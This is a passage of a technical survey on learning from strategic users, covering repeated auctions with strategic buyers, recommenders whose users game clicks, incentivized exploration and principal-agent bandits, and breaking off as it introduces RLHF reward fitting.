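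An ordinary bandit algorithm can keep Stackelberg regret low when there are only a few possible rules and users react only to the current one. It has to try each rule and count only the errors that the rule makes while deployed, since those errors reflect how users respond to it. If the learner saves time by scoring undeployed rules on old responses, the scores can be wrong because users might respond differently to those rules.

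Some of this reuse is safe. Suppose users can move their features by at most δ, and the learner sees features r. The user's original features are within δ of r, so their response to any other rule would be within 2δ of r. If a rule's boundary is more than 2δ from r, the rule would give the same decision whatever the user did, so the learner knows its loss without deploying it. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Grinder, uses this information to search all linear classifiers. Its Stackelberg regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic terms that increase as the data divide the set of classifiers more finely. The method needs a known limit on how far users can move.

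Information about who is coming next can also help. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) considers a learner that sees some context before each round, such as a weather forecast before a city sets its tolls. The learner knows the possible types of user but not which type will arrive. If both contexts and types can come in any order, regret can be linear. If a rule from a known class links contexts to types, the learner may be able to do much better.

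The Littlestone dimension, introduced earlier as a measure of worst-case mistakes, can greatly overstate the difficulty of this problem because it counts every confusion between two types, even when the same toll would suit both. Balcan and colleagues define a version that counts only confusions that increase the learner's loss, and prove that this version gives the best achievable regret.

### A buyer who plans ahead

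So far, each user has cared only about the present round. A buyer who returns every day may also care about tomorrow's price. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem in online advertising, where many auctions have only one bidder and the seller's minimum price determines the revenue.

Suppose a seller offers an advertising slot in each of 1,000 rounds to a buyer who values every slot at 0.8. The seller knows only that the value is between 0 and 1. It searches by bisection, asking 0.5 first, then 0.75 if the buyer accepts or 0.25 if the buyer refuses, and so on. After ten offers, it keeps charging the highest price the buyer has accepted.

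A truthful buyer accepts every price up to 0.8. A buyer who knows the method can instead answer every price as if the value were 0.1, refusing 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 and accepting 0.0625.

| | Truthful buyer | Buyer who pretends the value is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the first 10 rounds | 4 | 6 |
| Price in the other 990 rounds | 0.7998 | 0.0996 |
| Seller's revenue | 796.2 | 99.0 |
| Buyer's gain (value minus price) | 0.6 | 696.2 |
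| Seller's external regret | 3.8 | 1.0 |

The buyer's pretence costs the seller almost 700 but lowers the seller's external regret. When the buyer refuses every price above 0.1, the best fixed price in hindsight is 0.1, which would have earned 100. A standard bandit algorithm such as UCB1 would have a similar result.

Policy regret is also only 1.0. It replaces the seller's prices with a constant price but keeps the buyer's strategy, and a buyer with a cut-off of 0.1 would refuse a constant 0.8 every time. Amin and colleagues reject policy regret for this reason, as do Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*. The buyer chose that cut-off only because the seller was going to adjust its prices. If the seller had committed to 0.8, the buyer would have gained nothing by refusing.

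Amin and colleagues therefore let the buyer choose a new strategy for each alternative. Their *strategic regret* applies the idea of Stackelberg regret to a buyer who looks ahead. It compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from a truthful buyer. Here that price would earn 800, so the regret is 701.

| Measure | What the comparison holds fixed | Seller's regret |
|---|---|---|
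| External regret | The buyer's cut-off in each round | 1 |
| Policy regret | The buyer's strategy | 1 |
| Strategic regret | Only the buyer's value | 701 |

### How much patience costs the seller

A cleverer search cannot fully solve this problem if the buyer is as patient as the seller. Amin and colleagues prove that for every pricing algorithm there is some buyer against whom strategic regret is at least

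T_γ/12, where T_γ = γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_T.

The weight γₜ is how much the buyer cares about round t when play begins. Without discounting, every weight is 1, so their sum T_γ equals the number of rounds T. No seller can then guarantee sublinear regret, and over 1,000 rounds some buyer will cause the seller a regret of at least 83.

To earn nearly the full value from a buyer who values the slot at 0.1, the seller must sell to that buyer in almost every round at about 0.1. But a buyer who values the slot at 0.8 can get the same deal by giving the same answers. The seller must therefore either miss sales to buyers with low values or let buyers with high values pay less than the slot is worth to them.

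The seller can still learn the buyer's value, as long as it doesn't use what it learns to set prices. If it draws every price at random between 0 and 1, the buyer's answers don't affect later prices, so the buyer gains nothing by lying. The seller soon learns that the value is 0.8, but it earns an average of only 0.32 per round. Once it starts using the answers to charge 0.8, the buyer has a reason to change them.

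Discounting changes this. Let γₜ = γᵗ⁻¹, so that with γ = 0.9 each round matters 10% less to the buyer than the one before, and T_γ is about 10. Amin and colleagues suggest starting at a price of 1, lowering it slightly after each refusal, and keeping the first price that the buyer accepts. If the price falls by about 3% per refusal, as they recommend, the buyer in the example does best by refusing 15 offers and then paying 0.63. The seller earns about 617. Its regret is 183, which is far below 701 but still large because this buyer loses little by waiting.

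Mohri and Muñoz Medina discourage lying by having the seller repeat a refused price for several rounds. Under bisection, a buyer with γ = 0.9 would refuse the opening price of 0.5 to get lower prices later. If the seller repeats that price for 31 rounds, the buyer values anything afterwards at less than 4% of what it would be worth now, and their bound guarantees that the buyer will accept at once.

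Repetition also makes honest refusals costly, so the seller needs a search that leads to few of them. Kleinberg and Leighton designed one for truthful buyers. It raises the price in steps of 1/2 until the buyer refuses, then searches the last interval in steps of 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256, squaring the step each time. Each stage has at most one refusal, and its accepted prices lose at most about one unit of revenue in total, because smaller steps come with smaller losses per sale. Five stages are enough for 1,000 rounds and six for a million, so regret grows only like log log T.

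Drutsa (2019), in *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders*, reports that a version that penalizes refusals achieves the same rate against one strategic buyer with γ below 1, and that no algorithm has a better rate. Drutsa extends the upper bound on regret to several bidders by setting prohibitively high prices for all but one of them in each round.

The rate omits a constant that depends on the buyer's patience. With γ = 0.999, T_γ over 1,000 rounds is 632, so some buyer will cost the seller at least 53. The results also assume that each buyer's value never changes. Amin and colleagues defend discounting by pointing out that an advertisement for a film loses most of its value after the release. A seller should not rely on the log log T rate if its buyers are as patient as it is. If every round brings a new buyer and prices depend only on earlier buyers' answers,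 the problem disappears because no buyer can benefit from lying.

### When data from one algorithm mislead about another

Users of a recommender system may not discount the future in this way. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, assume that people think about how a platform will use their clicks but care little about when. In their model, a forward-looking user cares only about the long run, so the learner gains nothing by making the user wait.

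In the model, the learner announces its algorithm and a set of possible user models. In each round it makes a recommendation, sees the user's reaction and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A myopic user chooses the reaction with the greatest immediate benefit. A forward-looking user works out what the learner will eventually believe under each way of behaving, and chooses the behaviour with the best long-run result after subtracting any penalty for departing from myopic behaviour.

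The paper's example is a film recommender with three user models: people who click only on horror, only on comedy, or on everything. Suppose a viewer likes three of the four horror films and two of the four comedies. The viewer gains 1 from clicking on a liked film and loses 1 from clicking on a disliked one. The learner gains 1 from any click. It mostly recommends films in proportion to their estimated chance of a click. A small share of its recommendations are random, and the figures below leave these out.

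| Viewer's behaviour | Learner's conclusion | Films it recommends | Share clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic: clicks on all five liked films | Clicks on everything | All eight equally | 62.5% |
| Forward-looking: clicks only on the three liked horror films | Clicks only on horror | The four horror films | 75% |

The viewer gets better recommendations by hiding a taste for comedy, and the learner gets more clicks. As long as the algorithm stays the same, such behaviour never hurts the learner in this example, because a viewer who gains from it must be clicking at least as often.

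Now suppose the learner considers an algorithm that almost never shows films marked as toxic, a label that happens to cover the three liked horror films and the two disliked comedies. The learner believes that this viewer clicks on 75% of horror films and no comedies, so it predicts slightly fewer clicks than before. In fact, the viewer would switch to clicking only on the two liked comedies. The learner would then conclude that the viewer likes only comedy and would recommend little except those two films, so nearly 100% of recommendations would get a click. Because the learner doesn't predict this switch, it would reject a change that helps both sides.

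The model predicted the click rate under the old algorithm correctly, so a test on past data would not have revealed the problem. Cen and colleagues prove more generally that, even if a learner's models can describe any behaviour almost exactly, its predictions about a new algorithm can be nearly as wrong as possible for some users. This can happen when the new algorithm differs very little from the current one. They choose the user's tastes to produce this failure, so the proof gives no estimate of how often it happens. If users were myopic, the same learner could accurately predict the result of any reasonably smooth algorithm, because their behaviour would not change with the algorithm.

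Better models can also reduce the learner's payoff. Suppose another viewer likes two of the four horror films and one of the four comedies, and the original models assume a click rate of 99% within each favoured type. This viewer can pass as a horror fan by clicking only on the two horror films, and then likes 50% of the recommendations. The learner then adds a fourth model, of someone who clicks on half of all films regardless of type. This fits the viewer's clicks better than the horror model, which gives only a 1% chance of ignoring any horror film. The learner now recommends all eight films equally. The viewer would have to click on many disliked films to pass as a horror fan again, which isn't worth it. The viewer's best remaining choice is to click on all three liked films, so the click rate falls from 50% to 37.5%.

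### Algorithms that give users no reason to strategize

As a remedy, Cen and colleagues propose making honest behaviour worthwhile for users. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy if a user gains nothing in the long run by departing from myopic behaviour, and myopic behaviour gives the user a payoff of at least κ. The second condition is necessary because a platform could meet the first by recommending only videos that everybody hates, which would give nobody a reason to strategize.

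In the film example, a learner that recorded the first viewer's taste for each film separately could meet both conditions. The viewer could click on all five films they liked and then receive only those. Meeting both conditions is a better target for improving the model than fitting past clicks more closely, since the fourth model fitted the clicks well and still made things worse.

Trustworthiness can be expensive when the seller's and buyers' interests conflict. The seller that sets random prices gives buyers no reason to lie, but it earns 320 over the 1,000 rounds instead of 800. Amin and colleagues proved that no method can always avoid such a loss when the buyer does not discount future gains. The remedy is therefore better suited to recommenders that benefit from satisfying their users than to sellers that want to charge them more.

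An operator also has to know what users want before it can tell whether they would gain by strategizing. Cen and colleagues suggest offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback, but they test neither. A choice between a personalised and a chronological feed can help someone whose mood changes from day to day, but if the learner trains on that choice, users have one more signal to manage. Feedback buttons have the same weakness. In the music-player experiment, participants used them more after reading that the buttons counted. When users keep separate accounts for different interests, it is a sign that they still gain by strategizing.

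### Whether users are simply the environment

One could argue that none of this needs a new theory, because reinforcement learning already deals with actions that change later observations. The learner could treat the whole population as its environment and look for the best policy. Cen and colleagues themselves note that performative prediction can be viewed as a case of reinforcement learning.

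The reduction is formally possible if the *state*, the information that determines what happens next, includes everything that affects users' behaviour. For a buyer, that includes the slot's value to them, their patience, the past prices and answers, and their beliefs about the seller's algorithm. The seller observes only the prices and answers. Even these are hard to learn from, because 20 rounds of accepting or refusing can produce over a million histories, and the seller sees just one. Standard methods learn by visiting the same or similar states many times, so the seller would have to guess which histories are similar enough to treat as the same state.

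A seller also cannot return to the same starting position after a mistake, as a program learning a video game can, because buyers remember its earlier experiments. Recruiting new buyers partly solves this problem. The seller could assign each of several pricing algorithms to a separate group of buyers, treat each complete algorithm as a single action, and compare revenue after 1,000 rounds. The comparison would be valid if the buyers knew which algorithm they faced and did not influence one another, but each buyer would provide only one observation after 1,000 rounds.

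Some users are learning programs, such as automated bidders. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, against some of these programs, the number of interactions needed to find a nearly optimal commitment grows exponentially with the number of available actions. The paper shows that a sufficiently accurate simulator can reduce this to polynomial growth in a large class of games. An operator with a prediction of users' payoffs, but no guarantee of its accuracy, cannot in general ensure both near-optimal results when the prediction is good and low external regret when it is bad.

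The deeper difficulty is that the environment depends on the learning algorithm as well as on its actions. Reinforcement learning compares policies within one environment. If the seller treats the buyer with a cut-off of 0.1 as that environment, it will correctly find that 0.1 is the best price and still lose 701. The reduction to reinforcement learning works when users are myopic and the state records what they react to. It is also a reasonable approximation when each user influences the learner too little to make planning ahead worthwhile, as can happen in a large population.

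### When both sides try to predict each other

A learner that records the whole history may still fail to predict users who are also predicting the learner. Foster and Young prove this for a class of repeated games in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2012 online copy, first published in 2001).

One example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. The prizes are snacks and drinks that depend on the coins, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one.

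Suppose A confidently predicts that B will play tails. A will then play tails too. If B is also a good predictor, B will foresee this and play heads, making A's prediction wrong. Both players can therefore predict correctly only if at least one of them chooses at random. But a rational player does this only when both choices are exactly equally good. For example, if B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127, B's payoffs from the four possible outcomes must make heads and tails equally good at exactly that probability. Only finitely many histories are possible at any point, so B could have reached only finitely many predictions. If B's payoffs come from a continuous range, the chance that they make the two choices equally good at any of those predictions is zero.

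This version of the argument covers myopic players. The full theorem also covers players who look ahead, under these assumptions:

- Chance sets each player's payoffs once, independently and from a continuous range, before play begins.
- Everyone knows the distribution of payoffs, but each player knows only their own.
- Everyone sees all past actions.
- Each player chooses exactly the best strategy given their predictions, and discounts future payoffs.

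A player *learns to predict* if the average squared error of their forecasts for the next round goes to zero. Foster and Young show that in some games, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, whatever the players' initial beliefs and however they learn. The copy describes bad predictions in almost every period, but the journal abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) says they occur "a positive fraction of the time".

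Kalai and Lehrer had proved a more optimistic theorem, that players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some weight, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Foster and Young reply that this condition is hard to meet. For example, if each player believes the other is tossing a biased coin, each will respond by choosing heads or tails with certainty, so neither behaves as the other believes.

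The impossibility result has limited relevance to an operator. It depends on perfectly rational players, who never choose an even slightly worse option. It also concerns predictions made by the players, and Foster and Young point out that the average behaviour of both players can still follow a pattern that an observer could learn. A navigation app that needs to know only the usual number of cars on each road may therefore do well without predicting any one driver. An operator can also spare users from guessing what the learner will do by announcing a rule and keeping to it, although the learner still has to find out how users will respond.

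## Getting users to explore when they choose the actions and keep the rewards

A designer who announces a rule and keeps to it still gets no data about actions that nobody takes. In single-agent learning, the designer can solve this by adding an exploration bonus to the score the agent uses to choose actions, as in UCB1. The designer cannot change users' own rewards in this way. If a diner tries an unknown restaurant and the meal is bad, only that diner suffers, while later diners get most of the benefit of knowing about the restaurant, so each diner would rather let somebody else try it first.

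A learner that can't choose for users can still influence them by controlling what they know or by paying them. Kremer, Mansour and Perry introduced the information-based approach, *incentivized exploration*, in 2014. In their model, users arrive one at a time and each makes a single choice. The learner sees every choice and payoff, but a user sees only the learner's message. A recommendation is *incentive-compatible* if following it is a self-interested user's best choice, given what that user knows.

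### When everybody can see the results

*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Each reward is drawn only once, so everyone who takes the same action gets the same amount. Users know these probabilities but not the outcomes.

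Suppose all results are public. The first user takes action 1, which pays 0.5 on average, against 0.4 for action 2. If action 1 pays more than 0.4, which happens 60% of the time, every later user takes it too, because nobody learns anything new. Action 2 would have paid 1 in 40% of those cases, so users keep taking the worse action with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In these cases action 1 pays 0.7 on average, and each user loses 0.3. The expected loss is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 per user, for as long as users keep arriving.

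The failure also occurs when payoffs are noisy. *Exploration and Persuasion* proves that the chance that users who see everything never try action 2 is then at least the initial difference between the two expected payoffs. As results come in, the expected advantage of action 1 goes up and down, but on average it stays at its starting value, which is 0.1 in the example. If users ever switch to action 2, the advantage is zero or negative when they do. If they never switch, it is at most 1. For the average to be 0.1, the chance of never switching must therefore be at least 10%. In the example it is 60%, so the bound is loose. Making results public can work well when users' tastes vary enough that some try each action anyway, but the known guarantees for this need strong assumptions.

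### Hiding exploration among good recommendations

The learner can instead hide the results from users and send each one only a recommendation. Users know the learner's policy and their place in the queue, so they can work out what a recommendation implies.

The learner recommends action 1 to the first user. It recommends action 2 to the second user if action 1 paid at most 0.8, and action 1 otherwise. A second user who hears "action 2" learns only that action 1 pays somewhere between 0 and 0.8. Given that, both actions have an expected payoff of 0.4, so the user loses nothing on average by following the advice. Chakarov and colleagues lower the threshold to 0.799, which makes following the advice strictly better on average.

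If action 1 gave a reward of 0.7, a second user who had seen this would refuse a recommendation to try action 2. Users who see only the recommendation accept it because they would get the same one if action 1 had given 0.1 and action 2 were the better choice.

If action 1's payoff was above 0.8, nobody has tried action 2 yet, and the learner asks the third user to try it. The expected payoff of action 1 is then 0.9, so by itself, the request is against the user's interest. But by this point the learner has usually seen both payoffs, and it can mix the request with advice that is certain to be good.

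| What has happened | Probability | Advice to third user | Average gain from action 2 over action 1 | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 paid over 0.8, action 2 untried | 0.20 | Action 2 | 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 | −0.100 |
| Action 1 paid at most 0.8, action 2 paid 1 | 0.32 | Action 2 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | +0.192 |
| Action 1 paid at most 0.8, action 2 paid 0 | 0.48 | Action 1 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | (not advised) |

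A third user who hears "action 2" cannot tell which of the top two rows applies. The expected gain of 0.192 exceeds the expected cost of 0.100, so the user should follow the advice. Users get this advice with probability 0.52, so those who receive it gain about 0.18 on average by following it (0.092 / 0.52). From the fourth user onwards, the learner has observed both payoffs and recommends the better action.

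| User | Average payoff with public results | Average payoff with hidden results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.628 | 0.592 |
| 4 and later | 0.628 | 0.700 |

Hiding the results leaves the second and third users worse off by a total of 0.116, and every later user better off by 0.072. By the fifth user, the population as a whole is ahead. A learner that could assign actions might always give the second user action 2 and the third user the better action. The first three users would then get 1.600 in total, compared with 1.592 here, so the need to persuade users lowers their total reward by only 0.008 in this example.

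*Exploration and Persuasion* turns the idea into a general method. After some initial rounds of action 1, the learner flips a biased coin for each user. With a small probability ε it recommends whatever an ordinary bandit algorithm would like to try next. Otherwise it recommends the action that looks best on the data from the initial and exploratory rounds. Users cannot tell which kind of recommendation they got. They do best to follow it if

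ε < ⅓ · E[max(G, 0)],

where G is the expected advantage of action 2 given the initial results. The right-hand side measures how much good news about action 2 the learner can expect to have. It is enough to check this condition once, because additional data never reduce the value of honest advice.

In the example, one trial of action 1 gives G = 0.4 minus its payoff, and E[max(G, 0)] is 0.08. The condition therefore allows the learner to explore with 2.7% of users. This limit is conservative because the condition covers any bandit algorithm. If exploring always means recommending action 2, exploration lowers a user's payoff by 0.1 on average and honest advice raises it by 0.08, so any ε below 0.08/0.18, or 44%, would work.

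This method slows learning because only a share ε of users explore. Its regret is at most the bandit algorithm's regret multiplied by 1/ε, plus a term for the initial rounds.

### The condition on users' beliefs

Some actions are impossible to explore this way. When users' beliefs about the two actions are independent, the learner can persuade them to try action 2 only if action 1 might turn out worse than they expect action 2 to be. Suppose users know that action 1 pays between 0.45 and 0.55. This is always more than the 0.4 they expect from action 2, so nothing the learner finds out about action 1 could justify a switch. Users know this and ignore any recommendation to take action 2, although it would be better 40% of the time. No recommendation policy can reduce the resulting loss of 0.2 per user.

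With more than two actions, the same must hold for every pair. An action can be tried for the first time only if each of the others might turn out to be worse than users expect this one to be. In *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, Sellke and Slivkins prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this condition is necessary and sufficient when beliefs about the actions are independent.

### The price in samples

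Sellke and Slivkins also show that the extra regret from incentives can be limited to an initial period. They study Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm that recommends each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Once the learner has enough trials of every action, Thompson sampling is incentive-compatible without any changes. The number of trials needed depends on the number of actions and on users' beliefs, but not on how many users arrive later. Incentives therefore add a fixed amount to regret, whereas the coin-flip method multiplies it.

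The learner must decide in advance when to switch. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, users could infer something about the results from the timing, and they might stop following its recommendations.

The remaining question is how many users it takes to collect those first trials. A short argument gives a minimum. Whenever the learner recommends action 2, the user must expect it to be at least as good as action 1, and this must still hold when we add up over all T users. If the learner is certain to try action 2, at least one user takes it when it is worse, and at most T users take it when it is better. Therefore

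T ≥ (expected shortfall of action 2) / (expected advantage of action 2),

where both averages count cases of the other kind as zero. In the example the ratio is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and three users were enough. If action 2 paid 1 with a probability of 1% instead of 40%, the ratio would be 0.495/0.005, and the learner would need at least 99 users to be sure of a single trial.

This explains why exploration takes more users when beliefs are strong. A user who firmly believes action 2 is worse gives very little weight to the chance that it is better, so the denominator is tiny. Sellke and Slivkins find that the number of users needed typically grows only polynomially with the number of actions, but exponentially with the strength of beliefs, measured by the number of past observations that would produce the same confidence. It therefore helps an operator to collect data on a new action before users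 form strong opinions about it.

Familiarity with one action does much less harm. If people know their usual restaurant well and know little about the new ones, the number of users needed grows only polynomially with their confidence about the usual one. When they know two actions well, the growth is exponential again.

The number of actions can also matter more than usual. Suppose one restaurant can earn at most 6 out of 10, and diners expect 7 from each of the others. Diners will try the first restaurant only if they think all the others have disappointed, which becomes exponentially less likely as the number of others grows.

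Sellke and Slivkins use early results to speed up later exploration. The results make the learner's advice more valuable, so users will follow it even when it hides more exploration. Each phase therefore multiplies the chance that the learner has already tried an action by a constant factor. In the example, the third user accepted a worse gamble than the second because the learner's advice had become more valuable.

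All these results assume that beliefs about the actions are independent. Schiffer and Sellke (2025), in *Geometry Meets Incentives*, consider actions described by d features, with a payoff that depends linearly on them, so trying one action gives information about the others. Even so, earlier work had found cases where the first phase takes a number of users exponential in d. In those cases, the set of actions has sharp corners. If users favour an action at a corner, a little new information doesn't change their choice, so the learner can't use it to get them to try something else. When the actions form a ball, any new information shifts the favoured action slightly. The learner can use this shift to move users a small distance in an untried direction, learn from the result, and then move them twice as far. The number of users needed is then only polynomial in d.

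### Doing without a shared prior

The calculations above assume that the learner and all users start with the same beliefs (a common prior) and that each user knows their exact place in the queue. In *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026) drop both assumptions and find that users are easier to persuade when they don't know their exact place.

Suppose three users arrive in the example and none of them knows who is first. The learner recommends action 1 to the first, action 2 to the second whatever happened before, and the better action to the third. A user who knew they were second would refuse, but a user who hears "action 2" could also be third. By following the recommendation, the second user loses 0.1 on average and the third gains 0.2 on average, because action 2 yields 1 with probability 0.4, which is 0.5 more than action 1 yields. Following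 is therefore the better choice for a user who doesn't know their position, and the learner only has to hide that position.

The general result uses *swap regret*, the reward lost by not replacing every recommendation of one action with some other action. If swap regret is low, action 2 did about as well as any alternative, on average, over the rounds in which the learner recommended it. A user who does not know which round they are in faces that average. So an algorithm with low swap regret gives users little reason to disobey, even if they disagree about the odds and the learner knows nothing about their beliefs. External regret, which is easier to control, is enough if users believe that payoffs change only slowly.

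Each user must also think that every action has a reasonable chance of being the best by a clear margin, and the guarantee weakens in proportion as that chance shrinks. Finally, each user must be unsure of their place by more than about √T positions, so with a million users the uncertainty must cover well over a thousand places. Ramalingam and colleagues consider this condition mild, since people rarely know how many others used a service before them. It is less mild just after a launch, when a learner usually explores most, because the first hundred customers of a new app may well know that they are early.

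Following the advice is also only an approximate equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains much by ignoring it as long as everybody else follows it. This is weaker than incentive compatibility in the strict sense.

### When users have information of their own

Hidden exploration relies on users knowing less than the learner. But users can also get information elsewhere, as when drivers listen to traffic reports or diners hear from friends who have been to the restaurant. Chakarov and colleagues study what happens when the learner cannot see this information.

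In a variation of the example, each user has a 50% chance of privately seeing the whole history. An informed user will refuse action 2 if the reward from action 1 was above 0.4. The learner can't tell who is informed, so recommending action 2 is not incentive-compatible for every user. If the learner gives only advice that every user would follow, it can then recommend only action 1, and users again lose 0.072 each.

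The learner can solve this by recommending the exploratory action anyway and letting informed users refuse. Half of the users are uninformed and still find the advice reasonable, so the learner needs two attempts on average before someone accepts. It then knows both payoffs. The impossibility result therefore depends mostly on a definition that requires every user to obey, and exploration can succeed despite refusals as long as some users accept.

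If every user sees the history, no message from the learner can persuade them to explore. When action 1 has yielded more than 0.4, everyone knows that it has the higher expected reward, and the learner has no private information that could change their minds.

Chakarov and colleagues also allow messages that contain more than a recommendation. These help when users are indifferent and the learner cannot count on them to break ties in its favour. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of exactly 0.5 and action 2 gives a fixed reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The first user may choose either. If they choose action 2, the learner sends its reward to the second user. If they choose action 1, the learner sends a random number between 0.5 and 1. A second user who receives 0.8 knows that either action 2 gives 0.8 or nobody has tried it, in which case it gives 0.5 on average. Action 2 is better in the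 first case and equal on average in the second, so the user takes it, and the learner then knows both rewards.

Even these policies can fail if users have a little inertia. Suppose that action 1 gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, that action 2 gives very slightly less on average, and that users don't switch for tiny gains. They may all choose action 2 from the beginning. The learner then has no data about action 1 to share with them, although half of the time action 1 would give about twice the reward.

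### Paying users to explore

The learner can also pay users to explore, which works even when they can see earlier results. In the model of *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025), users report their rewards, and the learner pays the difference between the average reward of the action that looks best and that of the action it recommends. The same idea works in the example with public results. If action 1 gave a reward of 0.7, the second user expects to lose 0.3 by trying action 2, so the learner pays 0.3. The learner has to pay in 60% of cases, and the average payment in those cases is 0.3, so its expected spending is 0.18. Each later user gains 0.072 on average from what the learner finds out, so the total gain exceeds the expected spending after three later users.

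The calculation is easy because the learner knows what users expect, which it doesn't in a *principal-agent bandit*. There, the learner (the "principal") deals repeatedly with one user (the "agent"), and each gets a separate reward from the action the user picks. In every round the learner offers a payment for each action, and the user picks the action with the highest total of payment and their own estimated reward. The learner sees the user's choice and its own reward, but never the user's reward. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, give the example of a clinic that pays patients to take their medication. The clinic can often observe whether patients take it, but not how much the side effects bother them.

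The learner tries to pay as little as possible. If the user's estimates are 0.7 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 2, any payment above 0.3 is enough to get the user to choose action 2. The learner can search for this threshold by bisection, as the seller did in the repeated auctions.

Bisection assumes that the payment needed stays fixed. If the user is also learning, each accepted offer gives them a new observation of action 2 and changes their estimate of it. With the fixed payoffs of the running example, a single trial would change the payment needed from 0.3 to either 0.7 or zero. Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, handle this by having the learner keep paying for some plays of actions it already knows to be bad, which makes later searches for the right payment more reliable.

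When a user sometimes explores on their own, an experimental choice looks the same as a refusal, so Liu and Ratliff's learner repeats its searches several times and tests the payments it has found. The table shows how the resulting regret grows, compared with a learner that always knows the smallest sufficient payment. It omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| How the user behaves | Regret | At a million rounds |
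|---|---|---|
| Knows own average rewards, always picks the best total | √T | 1,000 |
| Learns own rewards, always picks the best-looking total | √T | 1,000 |
| Knows own average rewards, sometimes explores | T^(11/12) in 2023, now √T | 316,000, now 1,000 |
| Learns own rewards and sometimes explores | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

A user who is still learning therefore makes the learner's task only slightly harder, unless the user also experiments. The last two rows assume that experiments become rarer over time, at a rate the learner can bound. The √T rate for a learning user holds only for separate actions. When rewards depend linearly on features, the proven rate for a user who learns without exploring is T^(2/3).

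None of these users plans ahead. Dogan and colleagues say that their user does not try to work out how the learner sets payments. A patient who noticed that refusals lead to higher offers could skip doses on purpose, much as the forward-looking buyer in the repeated auctions refused good prices to get lower ones later. The regret rates in the table would not apply to such a patient.

### Whether real users would follow

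The theory of hidden exploration assumes that users know the policy, believe that the learner keeps to it, and correctly update their beliefs on a single word of advice. *Exploration and Persuasion* lists several ways people might depart from the theory's assumptions, including risk aversion, dislike of being singled out for experiments, and reluctance to follow advice that comes without evidence. Risk aversion alone would make the example fail. The second user chooses between an unknown payoff from 0 to 0.8 and a gamble between 0 and 1. Both have the same expected payoff, so a cautious person would refuse the gamble.

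One way to get users to explore is to show each of them a selected part of the past results without a recommendation, as in work by Immorlica and colleagues. Users draw their own conclusions, so the theory only needs an assumption about how people interpret a fixed set of results. The learner's regret is still close to the best possible.

The behavioural evidence described earlier is mixed. The music-player experiment suggests that it matters what people believe about a policy, but the Kenyan participants' mistakes under secret rules suggest that many people are poor at working out the information a learner withholds. Neither experiment tested this kind of advice. Payments have more direct support. Dogan and colleagues cite medical research in which financial rewards improved how well patients followed their prescriptions. That research shows only that payments change behaviour, and we can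 infer little from it about the regret of a scheme that adjusts them.

An operator that randomises recommendations to measure compliance should measure it separately for unfamiliar actions. Average compliance may be high just because most recommendations are for actions people would have chosen anyway.

Commitment is a harder problem because the learner can gain by breaking its policy. If it recommended action 2 to the second user in every case, it would learn both payoffs one round sooner, and no single user could detect this. But if users suspected it, the recommendation would tell them nothing about action 1, so they would expect 0.5 from action 1 and all refuse to take action 2. The policy works only while users trust the learner to follow it, so an operator that relies on it would do well to let outsiders audit the recommendations.

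### The ethics of withholding results

Even a learner that follows the policy it committed to sometimes recommends an action that is bad for the user, given the rewards it has observed. With probability 0.4, action 1 yields between 0.4 and 0.8, and the second user gives up 0.2 on average by following the recommendation. With probability 0.2, action 1 yields more than 0.8, and the third user gives up 0.5 on average.

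The usual defence of withholding results is that users know the policy and still do best to follow it. That is true given what they know, but the learner controls what they know. If it published its results, the second user would get 0.58 instead of 0.50. Incentive compatibility guarantees only that following the advice is better than ignoring it, which is a much lower standard than acting in the user's interest. A stronger defence is that somebody who did not know their place in a long queue would choose a policy that hides results over one that publishes them, since almost everyone in the queue gains from it. This is persuasive for restaurants and films, but much less so for medical treatment, where one bad outcome can outweigh many small gains and patients expect to hear what their doctor knows. The random number in the message policy is harder still to defend, because anyone who had not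 read the policy would take it for a real result.

Paying users to explore avoids the secrecy, but Schiffer and Sellke note that whether paying for initial exploration is possible depends on the regulatory and ethical constraints of each application.

A compromise would be to let users opt out and see all the results. Those who opted out would be like the informed users in the model of Chakarov and colleagues, and exploration would continue more slowly with the rest. But a purely self-interested user who arrives early always gains by opting out. If everyone did, the results would in effect be public again, so the compromise depends on some users accepting a small expected loss to benefit later users.

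## Learning a reward from feedback that users can shape

The schemes in the previous section assume that the learner finds out how well each action turned out, but many learners must rely on what users report. For example, a chatbot's operator usually can't observe whether an answer helped anyone, so it asks people which answers they like and trains the model to produce similar ones.

### From comparisons to a reward

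The main method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The learner then fits a reward r to their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

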